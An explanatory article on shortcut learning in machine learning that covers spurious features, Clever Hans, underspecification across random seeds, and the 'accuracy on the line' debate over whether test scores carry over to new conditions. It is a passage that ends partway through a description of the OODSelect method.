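# Shortcut learning: why high test accuracy may not carry over to new conditions

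## What a shortcut is

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model gets right answers by relying on patterns that do not hold everywhere. The model scores well on data like its training data, but its score drops when conditions change. A standard example is a network that recognises cows in ordinary photographs but misses a cow on a beach, because most of the cows in its training data stood on grass and it learned to use grass to identify them. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups this and many similar failures under one name. Its other examples include a pneumonia detector that detected which hospital an X-ray came from, and image classifiers that rely on an object's texture and largely ignore its shape.

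### How a classifier learns, and how its makers test it

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. For example, it might sort photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Its designers collect examples, label each one with the correct answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. Through this procedure, the model learns a decision rule, a fixed way of getting from input to answer. Features are the properties of the input that the rule responds to. A feature may be something a person would point to, such as a webbed foot, or a pattern of pixels that no person would notice.

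The usual procedure is empirical risk minimization, or ordinary training for short. It searches for the rule f that makes the average error on the training data as small as possible:

average error = (1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x is an input, y is its label, n is the number of training examples, and the loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Every example has the same weight, whatever group it belongs to. The formula doesn't specify how the model should reach its answers. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, points out that a network learning to sort birds receives images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

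A rule could bring the error to zero by memorising every training example, so the designers split the collection at random into a training set and a test set, and judge the model on the test set, which is held back from training. The random split makes the two sets alike in everything except which examples they contain. If nine in ten waterbirds in the collection stand in front of water, about nine in ten do so in each set. If one photographer signed many of the waterbird pictures, the signature appears in both sets.

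*A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) shows how alike randomly drawn sets of images are. Liu and He drew three sets at random from a single collection of Flickr photographs and trained a network to identify which set each image came from. With up to 10,000 images per set, the network could memorise its training images perfectly. On new images it scored about 33%, no better than chance, because the random draw had left no systematic difference between the sets for it to learn. A random split therefore exposes memorisation, but it cannot expose reliance on a pattern that the training and test data share.

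A same-source test, or in-distribution test, uses unseen examples from the same source as the training data. A new-condition test, or out-of-distribution test, uses examples from a systematically different source, such as another hospital or country.

Researchers usually report accuracy, the share of examples that the model gets right. When the model gives each case a score instead of a label, they often report AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.6, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs, the model ranks three correctly and ties on one, so the AUC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

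### Cues that track the answer, and cues that stop

A cue is any property of an input that a model can use to predict the answer. In the bird photographs, the shape of the bill, the water behind the bird and the photographer's signature are all cues. The intended rule is the method the designers wanted the model to learn for predicting the answer, which in this case is to look at the bird.

The agreement rate of a cue is the share of examples in which it points to the correct answer. If the background fits the bird in 180 of 200 photographs, the background has an agreement rate of 90%. Those 180 photographs are aligned examples, and the other 20, in which the background points to a wrong answer, are conflicting examples. A rule that uses only the background will score about 90% on any random split of this collection while getting every conflicting photograph wrong. On photographs from a zoo,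 where ducks stand on concrete, the same rule may do worse than random guessing.

A shortcut is a decision rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails when the cue it relies on no longer predicts the answer. Classifying a bird by the background of its photo is an example. The background is a spurious feature, because its link with the answer holds in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. The bird's body is a core feature, because its link with the answer holds in every setting of interest.

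*Navigating Shortcuts* separates two origins of spurious features. Some come from the world. Waterbirds really do spend more time near water, so even a perfectly representative collection would show that correlation. Others come from the sampling, like the signature, which is linked to waterbirds only in this collection. Gathering data more carefully can remove the second kind.

The survey also defines "spurious" differently. It counts a correlation as spurious whenever the feature has no part in the intended way of solving the task, even if the correlation is perfect. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. Someone who wants to sort birds by habitat should use the background, and then the bill is the spurious feature. Of the two definitions, only the survey's covers an unintended cue that never fails.

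### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues built a toy problem to show that many rules can fit the same data. They trained networks to tell 2,000 white stars from 2,000 white moons, each on a 200-by-200-pixel canvas. The stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left quarter of the canvas, and the moons in the top left or bottom right.

Their taxonomy starts from all possible decision rules and narrows in steps. Most rules fail even on the training data. "Say star whenever there is a white pixel" is one, since moons have white pixels too. Among the rules that do fit the training data, some overfit: they give the right output for the training images and not for new images from the same source, as Liu and He's network did when it memorised its photographs. The rules that also pass a same-source test are the ones that do well on ordinary benchmarks, and the toy problem has at least three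 of them. A model can go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller than the stars), or by location. People would call shape the intended rule. The other two are shortcuts, and only a change of conditions brings them out:

| Rule | Training images | New images, same placement | Shapes moved at random | Sizes varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any white pixel means star | about half right | about half right | about half right | about half right |
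| Memorised training images | right | about half right | about half right | about half right |
| Location | right | right | about half right | right |
| Number of white pixels | right | right | right | fails |
| Shape | right | right | right | right |

The first network was fully connected, so every unit in its first layer received every pixel. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images and also classified new images well when they kept the same placement. When Geirhos and colleagues tested it on 1,000 stars and 1,000 moons at positions across the whole canvas, its accuracy fell to 51.0%.

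The 51% accuracy suggests that the network was following a rule based on location rather than guessing. In roughly half of the scattered images, the shape still landed in one of its usual quarters, and the network had already shown that it could classify such images. To finish at 51%, it must have got nearly all the others wrong, calling stars moons and moons stars.

A second, convolutional network scored 100% on both the training images and the scattered ones. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, and this one then averaged the results over the whole image, which left little information about position. Both networks had seen the same images and fitted them equally well, but they differed in inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data just as well.

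A test under new conditions rules out only the cues that those conditions change. Scattering the shapes does not change how many white pixels they have, so a network that counted white pixels would also have scored 100%. The result therefore does not show that the convolutional network had learned shape.

### Where the idea came from

The worry is older than computers. In 1904 a horse called Hans was famous in Berlin for answering questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes the experiments that explained the horse's performance. He gave Hans the same kinds of problem when the questioner knew the answer and when nobody present did. Hans tapped out numerals shown on cards correctly 98% of the time in the first case and 8% in the second. With sums, he got 29 of 31 right when the questioners knew the result, and 3 of 31 when each of them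 knew only one of the two numbers.

Large blinders narrowed the matter further. Hans answered correctly 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. Pfungst eventually spotted the cue: questioners leaned forward slightly after putting a problem, which started the tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk of the head when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. They did not know they were doing it. Once Pfungst could make the movements on purpose, the question ceased to matter. He asked for 13, stayed bent until 20, and got 20. (Some retellings, *Navigating Shortcuts* among them, place the cue in the questioner's face. Pfungst found that a questioner could turn his back and still stop the horse.)

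The ordinary demonstrations had all been same-source tests. The questioner knew the answer, so the head movement and the correct number occurred together nearly every time. More demonstrations of the same kind would therefore have added no new information.

Geirhos and colleagues also recount an experiment in which rats seemed to learn to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability when the experimenters controlled for odour. The evidence is weaker than for Hans because it comes from a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, confirmed by email in 2019, without published figures.

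The best-known story of a shortcut in computing is probably false. In the story, an army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network did very well, but then somebody noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on sunny days and those without tanks on cloudy days. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions, which differ on the decade, the army, the number of photographs and even the cue, which is sometimes shadows and sometimes the way the film was developed. The earliest printed version that Branwen found is a 1992 article in which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus call it a legend, and no version leads back to a first-hand report.

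In 1964, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall published work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs, but neither their paper nor Kanal's later recollections mention such a failure. The story most likely began with a question from Edward Fredkin, who recalled in 2013 that, after a talk some fifty years earlier, he had suggested that the network being presented had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. No one is known to have checked whether he was right.

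In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 object-recognition datasets an image came from. Most of the datasets were meant to be as varied as possible, yet the classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When the images were cropped to show only cars, a classifier choosing among five datasets was still right 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One dataset had many cars seen from the side, and another had many racing cars.

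They then trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. Average precision, which rises as a classifier ranks more of the true cars ahead of everything else, averaged 53.4 on the collection a classifier was trained on and 27.5 on the others. Some of that gap could reflect differences in difficulty between collections, but that wouldn't explain why the classifier trained on a test set's own images did best on five of the six sets and lost only narrowly on the sixth, by 35.2 to 36.0.

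The signature persists in larger collections. Liu and He repeated the naming game with three huge sets of web images, training a network on a million images from each. The network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, though they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked.

Researchers disagree about what the network picks up. Liu and He thought most of the signal was not technical residue, because accuracy was still 78.4% after every image was shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) traces the signal to low-level differences in resolution rather than to what the images depict. On either account, networks easily identify an image's source from features that people mostly miss.

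### Three views of a test score

Researchers disagree about how much the possibility of shortcuts should lower confidence in a high score on test data from the same source as the training data. Some think such a score is weak evidence of how a model will behave once the cue it relies on stops predicting the answer, because the model could have earned the score with either the intended rule or a shortcut. Others think scores carry over to new data fairly well, with some loss, and that dramatic failures are rarer than the stories suggest. A third group thinks a cue that predicts the answer is a legitimate feature, and that "shortcut" describes the gap between what the designers asked for and what they intended.

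## The view that a same-source test says little

Researchers who put little weight on a same-source score start from a point of logic that applies to every learning method.

### What a held-out test guarantees

Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that the score on a same-source test is an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy on future examples from that source, if the designers draw the test examples at random and never use them to choose the model. With 10,000 test examples, the chance that the estimate is off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand. Statistical learning theory, the branch of mathematics behind this guarantee, offers no such guarantee for data from a different distribution.

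Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish two inferences that people draw from a test score. A generalization inference goes from the test set to further data of the same kind. It holds if the model is independent of the test data and the test set has enough examples, all drawn independently from one distribution. An extrapolation inference goes from one benchmark to others. For this, they require evidence that performance stays similar across the relevant alternative datasets and problems. That evidence has to come from outside the original test, however carefully the test was built.

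The argument against relying on the score then runs as follows:

1. Take two decision rules that give the same output for every input the source produces. One is the intended rule and the other is a shortcut.
2. Any test drawn from that source contains only such inputs, so the two rules give the same answers and get the same score.
3. A larger test adds more inputs on which the rules agree. The scores are still equal after a billion examples.
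4. The score is therefore no evidence for one rule over the other. Separating them takes either data from somewhere else or an assumption about which rule the training is likely to have produced.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes an experiment of this form. Models learn to classify strings of brackets, and two rules fit the training strings: the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones, or the brackets nest properly. The rules differ only on strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but don't nest properly. On a test made of such strings, a model that learned the nesting rule scores 100% and one that learned the counting rule scores 0%.

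Most real shortcuts do disagree with the intended rule now and then, even within the source. The argument then weakens by degrees, because the gap between two rules' scores can never exceed the share of inputs on which they disagree:

|accuracy(f) − accuracy(g)| ≤ P(f(x) ≠ g(x))

If two rules disagree on one test input in a thousand, their test scores differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, even if such inputs become common later.

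### Two models with the same score

Suppose the background fits the bird in 95% of a collection of photographs. Model A leans on the background. It classifies 99% of the aligned photographs correctly but only 40% of the conflicting ones. Model B pays the background no attention and gets 96% of both kinds right. With an agreement rate of p, a model's overall accuracy is

p × (accuracy on aligned examples) + (1 − p) × (accuracy on conflicting examples)

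For model A on the original collection, that comes to 0.95 × 99% + 0.05 × 40%, or 96.05%. The table gives the result for other agreement rates, assuming nothing else about the photographs changes.

| Agreement rate | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 96% |
| 95% (the original collection) | 96.05% | 96% |
| 50% | 69.5% | 96% |
| 5% | about 43% | 96% |

On the original collection, the models differ by 0.05 points. With 10,000 test photographs, a score near 96% varies by about 0.2 points from one random draw to the next, so a test of that size could not reliably detect the difference. A much larger test could, but anyone who then picked the model with the higher score would pick model A, whose accuracy collapses when the backgrounds change.

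Scoring the conflicting photographs separately reveals model A's weakness. A random test set of 1,000 photographs contains about 50 of them, and model A gets about 20 right, while model B gets 48. This requires no new data, but someone has to suspect the background and sort the photographs by it, which is much harder when the cue is a faint pattern of pixels than when it is as visible as water. Grote and colleagues also note that, outside textbook cases, it can be difficult to say whether relying on a given statistical relationship helps or harms a model.

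When the agreement rate is 100%, the check is impossible because the collection has no conflicting photographs to separate out. Model A scores 99%, three points ahead of model B, and no analysis of their answers on that test set will reveal the weakness. Someone who suspected the problem could photograph ducks on concrete, but those pictures would be data from another source.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

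In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested whether the possible problem described so far occurs in ordinary practice. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They trained the same model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the network's starting values. They confirmed that the models matched on the standard test, then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the standard test does not cover.

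In an experiment on images, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies scored 75.9% on the standard test, give or take 0.11 points, but their scores varied far more on corrupted photographs. Scores also varied more among ten models that analyse photographs of the retina when the photographs came from a type of camera absent from the training data.

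D'Amour and colleagues also trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI, the standard test for this task, all 100 scored between 83.4% and 84.4%. They then stress-tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which simple rules of thumb, such as counting shared words, often give the wrong answer. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.07, where 1 would mean that both tests ranked the models in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. So for finding a model that did well on HANS, choosing the one with the best MNLI score was hardly better than choosing at random. They also measured how closely language models' outputs followed gender cues, and found correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the run.

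McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, looked more closely at the same pair of tests. They too trained 100 versions of BERT from identical pretrained weights, varying only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer. Scores on MNLI ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. The models also tended to give the same answers, with all 100 getting the same 6,526 of 9,815 questions right and the same 526 wrong. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% when the models had to recognize that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", a task where guessing would score 50%.

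Two details limit that result. The models were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories of question in HANS. The highest score, 66.2%, was also only modestly better than guessing, so probably none of the 100 models had properly learned the difference between a subject and an object.

The pattern also appears in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports on a language model adapted to transcribe speech, with six runs that differed only in their seed. On held-out recordings from the training source, their word error rates lay within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they lay 8.57 points apart, and the best run on the first set was the worst on the second. (With six runs, that reversal would happen by chance one time in six. The size of the spread is the stronger evidence.)

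*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) points out that two runs of the same medical-imaging model can differ by a statistically significant margin. A significant difference between two designs may therefore reflect only the random seed. The paper's simulations show how much more evidence is needed to claim that one model beats another once the analysis accounts for this.

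D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. The table of bird models shows both. At an agreement rate of 95%, models A and B are nearly tied, and which one a training run produces may depend on chance. At 100%, the shortcut scores higher, so a procedure that searches for the best score will tend to find it every time. Underspecification is the more hopeful diagnosis because a model as good as B exists with no loss of test accuracy, though the designers can't identify it from the score.

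### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the general form of this problem in the 1940s. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a version in which a thing is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every observation so far that supports "emeralds are green" supports "emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims make different predictions for emeralds after that date.

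Goodman answered the objection that green is the simpler idea by arguing that simplicity depends on vocabulary. People whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030 and green afterwards) would find green contrived, because they could only express it as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards".

Aaronson and colleagues restate the riddle using a classifier of cats and dogs. In their example, the top-left pixel happens to be red in every training photograph. One rule labels each photograph by the animal it shows, and another does the same but swaps the two labels whenever that pixel is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a network could represent either one about as easily, but they give opposite answers for every new photograph in which that pixel is yellow.

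Machine learning's no-free-lunch theorems show, roughly, that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible way of labelling the unseen inputs. Researchers often trace these theorems to David Hume, who asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Lauc (2018), in *How Gruesome are the No-free-lunch Theorems for Machine Learning?*, argues that they formalise Goodman's riddle instead. The distinction matters for shortcuts because a hospital may accept that next year's X-rays will resemble this year's and still not know in which respects.

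Goodman called predicates such as "green" projectible, meaning that people can properly extend them to new cases. Buckner, in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), discusses an evolutionary account in which green things strike people as alike because recognising them helped our ancestors survive. Neural networks have no such ancestry, and they use some features that people cannot make sense of. A network may therefore readily learn a rule that no person would consider.

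The data can't decide between rules that fit it equally well, so a further assumption is needed. Aaronson and colleagues prove a theorem about one such assumption, that the correct rule is sparse, meaning that it depends on at most k of the n features in the input. Suppose this holds, and training returns a sparse rule that fits a large enough sample, where the necessary size grows roughly in proportion to k × log n. Then, with high probability, the learned rule will also be accurate on any new source in which the features used by either rule have the same joint distribution as before, however the other features change. Sparsity excludes the rule with the yellow corner, because that rule needs two features where one is enough.

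Ordinary shortcuts are harder to rule out. If the corner pixel were red for every cat and yellow for every dog, the rule "red means cat" would depend on a single feature, so a preference for sparse rules would not exclude it. The theorem would not help either, because its guarantee holds only if the pixel and the animal keep occurring together as they did in training, and a shortcut fails when they stop. To know whether the guarantee applies, the designers must know which features the learned rule uses, which they did not learn from the test score. A preference for simplicity, which favours green over grue, can even favour the shortcut, and models often do learn the easier cue in training.

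### Reliable over which cases?

A claim that a model is reliable has to specify a class of cases. Philosophers of statistics call the difficulty of choosing that class the reference class problem. Buchholz (2023) writes that an individual belongs to several classes at once, and that the statistical evidence may differ between them. For example, model A is right on 96.05% of bird photographs and on 40% of photographs with a conflicting background. A photograph of a duck on concrete belongs to both classes, so someone deciding whether to believe the model's answer has to choose between the two figures.

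Buchholz argues that deep networks can overcome some instances of the problem. It is hard to see how that could help when the agreement rate is 100%, because the training data then contain no conflicting cases from which a network could learn that such cases form a separate class.

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process. He argues that practically every machine learning model is unreliable when measured over all possible inputs. He cites an experiment in which an image classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but got 97% of possible poses wrong, and mistook an overturned fire truck for a bobsled. Yet people seem able to form justified beliefs from such systems within their normal range. Buijsman therefore proposes measuring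 reliability locally, over inputs similar to the one at hand.

This gives sensible verdicts on the bird models as long as "similar" takes in the background. Model A is then reliable about a duck on a pond and unreliable about a duck on concrete. If similarity depends only on the bird, the two photographs fall into the same class, and the model can't be reliable about one and unreliable about the other. Choosing a measure of similarity therefore requires some idea of what the model responds to, which brings back Goodman's difficulty. The range of similar cases also has to be wide enough to rule out an accidental connection between input and output, as Grote and colleagues note in discussing Buijsman's proposal. If the range included only ducks on ponds, a model that responded only to the water would count as reliable about ducks.

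### A missing guarantee is not a failure rate

The argument shows that a same-source score cannot guarantee transfer, but not how often transfer occurs, so it doesn't imply that models usually fail on new data. It applies to the cats and dogs with a yellow corner pixel, where, as Aaronson and colleagues remark, nobody seriously expects a practical system to go wrong. It also applies to the expectation that emeralds will still be green in 2030.

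The experiments with random seeds add evidence, but they don't provide a failure rate either. Researchers generally design stress tests around weaknesses they already suspect, so the spread on HANS is a poor estimate of the spread in everyday use. The loss of accuracy also depends on how much conditions change. If the agreement rate in the bird photographs fell from 95% to 90%, model A would still score 93.1%, a loss of about three points. How much agreement rates change in practice has to be measured, and studies that retest many models on fresh data have often found that scores carry over in a fairly regular way.

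## The view that test accuracy carries over to new data

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how well scores carry over in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They built new tests for two of the most heavily used image recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small images in ten categories), and ran existing models on them. Every model lost accuracy, but the models' ranking stayed almost exactly the same. Later studies found the same pattern under larger changes of conditions. This pattern is the main evidence that a model with a better score on the usual test will also do better elsewhere.

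### Rebuilding two famous tests

Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost ten years, so the high scores might have reflected a fit to those images. To check, Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They drew the new images from the same sources, using Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period for ImageNet. They hired online workers to select the ImageNet pictures, as the original team had, and two graduate students did the work of CIFAR-10's student labellers.

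The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the accuracy of a method older than deep networks fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, the top model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. It fell six points when an answer counted as right if the correct label was among the model's five best guesses, and the field had taken about five years to gain that much.

The losses were very regular. On ImageNet, a model's new score was close to

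new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points

For example, ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on the original test. The formula gives 66.7% for the new test, and the model scored 67.0%. The slope for CIFAR-10 was 1.69. Both slopes are above 1, so each point gained on the old test brought more than a point on the new one. If years of tuning had only fitted models to the old images, later models should have gained less and less on new ones. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have inflated every score by about the same amount.

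"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that the new images were slightly harder than the originals. For each candidate image, the researchers had recorded the share of workers who agreed that it showed the category. When they chose new images with about the same agreement as the originals, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. When they chose the images with the highest agreement, it was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set. All the new images had correct labels and came from the same pool.

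This helps the case for transfer because it traces the loss to harder images rather than to a rule that had stopped working. It also shows how much a score depends on small choices in assembling a test. People did about equally well on the old and new CIFAR-10 images, so whatever made the new ones harder for the models barely affected people.

### A line across thousands of models

A rebuilt test is a mild change of conditions. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same regularity under larger changes. They trained models on data from one source, tested each on data from that source and from a different one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. The study included more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training example, to modern neural networks.

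Accuracy is awkward to plot because it cannot exceed 100%, and a one-point gain matters more near that limit. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled both axes with the probit function, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1, 97.7% into 2 and 99.9% into about 3, which spreads out the accuracies near 100%. The points lay closer to a straight line after this rescaling.

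The table gives R², the share of the variation in rescaled new-condition accuracy that a straight line accounts for. If R² were 1, every model would fall exactly on the line.

| Training source | New condition | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Images from another collection, CINIC-10 | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
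| ImageNet | The rebuilt test of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Rendered objects | Different lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

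Training a model for longer, adding data from the same source or changing its settings generally moved it along the line rather than off it. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. In these experiments, the models with the highest test accuracy also did better under new conditions than lower-scoring models, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models often gained their last few points by exploiting a cue that later fails. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) likewise found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched methods designed for new conditions.

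A high R² can accompany a large loss of accuracy. On the rebuilt ImageNet test, R² was 0.996, but typical models lost 11 or 12 points. Accuracy on the line means that the loss is predictable and that models with higher accuracy on the original test usually have higher accuracy on the new one.

It is also consistent with the random-seed experiments, in which MNLI scores barely predicted HANS scores. Those hundred models scored within about one point of each other on MNLI, whereas Recht's ImageNet models ranged from 21% to 83% on the original test. A line that is accurate to within a few points can separate weak models from strong ones without helping to choose between models that are nearly tied.

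### Effective robustness

A model can do well under new conditions because it is more accurate in general or because it copes unusually well with the change. Effective robustness measures the second. It is the model's accuracy under new conditions minus the accuracy predicted from its same-source accuracy by a line fitted to models trained only on the original source. For a model that scores 78% on the original ImageNet test, the line predicts about 66.4% on the rebuilt test. If the model actually scored 70% on the rebuilt test, its effective robustness would be 3.6 points, and if it scored 64%, it would be −2.4 points.

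Many apparent improvements have an effective robustness near zero. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist tiny input changes designed to mislead it, and its result fell almost exactly on the line.

Training on data from another source sometimes narrowed the gap between accuracy on the old and new tests. Miller and colleagues applied models trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 images without further training. These models lay above the usual line, closer to equal accuracy on the two tests. Further training on CIFAR-10's own images, called fine-tuning, returned such models to the usual line. Some of the original drop therefore probably came from patterns that models learn from the training source. Some of the drop remained without that training, which fits the idea that the new images were harder.

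### Where the line breaks down

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, models classify tissue images from several hospitals by whether they contain tumour. Models that scored 95% on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to each pixel, R² was only 0.44.

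They offer a simple theory of when a line should appear. Two classes of points form round clouds in a space with d dimensions, where each dimension is one feature, and a linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The change of conditions does three things: it multiplies the distance between the clouds by α, multiplies their spread by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. For any linear classifier chosen without knowledge of that direction,

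Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(original accuracy)

The likely error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier that scored 95% should score about 87.5% under the new conditions. The random push has little effect because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses.

The theory also explains some of the failures. It requires the clouds to keep the same shape, though their size can change. Adding noise independently to each pixel changes their shape, because neighbouring pixels in real images vary together. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

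The assumption that conditions change in a random direction matters more for shortcuts. If a bird classifier relies on water in the background and the new photographs come from a zoo, conditions have changed in precisely the direction the classifier uses. Miller and colleagues note that the linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on new data can disappear when an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. The zoo photographs have a similar effect on this classifier, even though nobody chose them to defeat it.

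Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the line can even slope downwards. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below five. They coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label, and deliberately mislabelled some of them. Training continued until the networks had memorised every example, including the mislabelled ones. The new-condition test had correct labels and a weaker link between colour and label. Networks that scored higher on the training source also scored higher on this test when few training labels were wrong, but scored lower when many were.

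The same reversal occurred with more than 400 models trained on satellite images in which the region was linked to the label. Sanyal and colleagues had corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5, which is very heavy noise. Without the corruption, test accuracy and accuracy under new conditions were positively related. The relationship also stayed positive, though weaker, when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. The planted cue alone therefore did not reverse the ranking, which supports the transfer view.

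Sanyal and colleagues' explanation involves nuisance features, which are properties of the input that are irrelevant to the task. A network can fit a wrongly labelled picture only by using something peculiar to that picture, and this gives a little weight to many nuisance features. These small weights barely reduce accuracy on data from the same source. But if new conditions shift many of the features in an unfavourable direction at once, the effects add up. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers under such conditions, the chance of misclassifying a point that was previously classified correctly is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of nuisance features in use.

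More data may not help, because at a fixed rate of labelling errors, a larger dataset contains more errors to memorise. In simulations, enlarging a noisy dataset raised accuracy on data from the same source but lowered it under new conditions.

### Do the benchmarks break the cue?

A model that relies on a shortcut will pass a test under new conditions if the cue still works there. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that this usually happens. They derive the conditions under which a change of data source will reveal reliance on a spurious feature, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still showed accuracy on the line. They call such benchmarks misspecified because researchers use them to measure resistance to spurious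 features, but the benchmarks don't test it.

*Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), uses X-rays of collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relied on the tube would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Suppose researchers tested models on images from a second hospital where most of the patients with a collapsed lung also had tubes. The cue would still work despite the new scanners and patients, and the model that best detected tubes might score highest.

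*OoD Bench* (2022) had already distinguished two kinds of change. In a diversity shift, the new data contain things the training data lacked, such as drawings when the model was trained only on photographs. In a correlation shift, the relationship between a feature and the label changes. The paper recommends testing on both kinds, since a method that handles one may not handle the other.

Defenders of the transfer view can reply that nobody selected the standard benchmarks for favoring shortcuts, and that the benchmarks include real changes of camera, region and year. If most of them leave the useful cues intact, perhaps most changes in practice do too. This argument has some force, but the benchmarks are not a random sample of the conditions in which models are used. Researchers took the datasets they could obtain and divided them by whatever labels came with them, such as the name of the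 hospital. Benchmarks chosen because the line fails on them would be no more representative, and they could not show how often cues fail in use either.

### Finding the images on which better models do worse

A benchmark might also contain many conflicting examples whose effect disappears in the average. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such examples with a method they call OODSelect. It works in four steps:

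1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same source, and measure each one's same-source accuracy.
2. Record which new-condition examples each model gets right.
3. Give every example a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust the weights by small steps until accuracy on the weighted examples has the lowest possible correlation with same-source accuracy. A penalty keeps the total weight near a chosen number, which sets the size of the subset.
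4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the search. The search uses 60% of the models, a further 20% serve to choose among its results, and the last 20% provide the reported figures.

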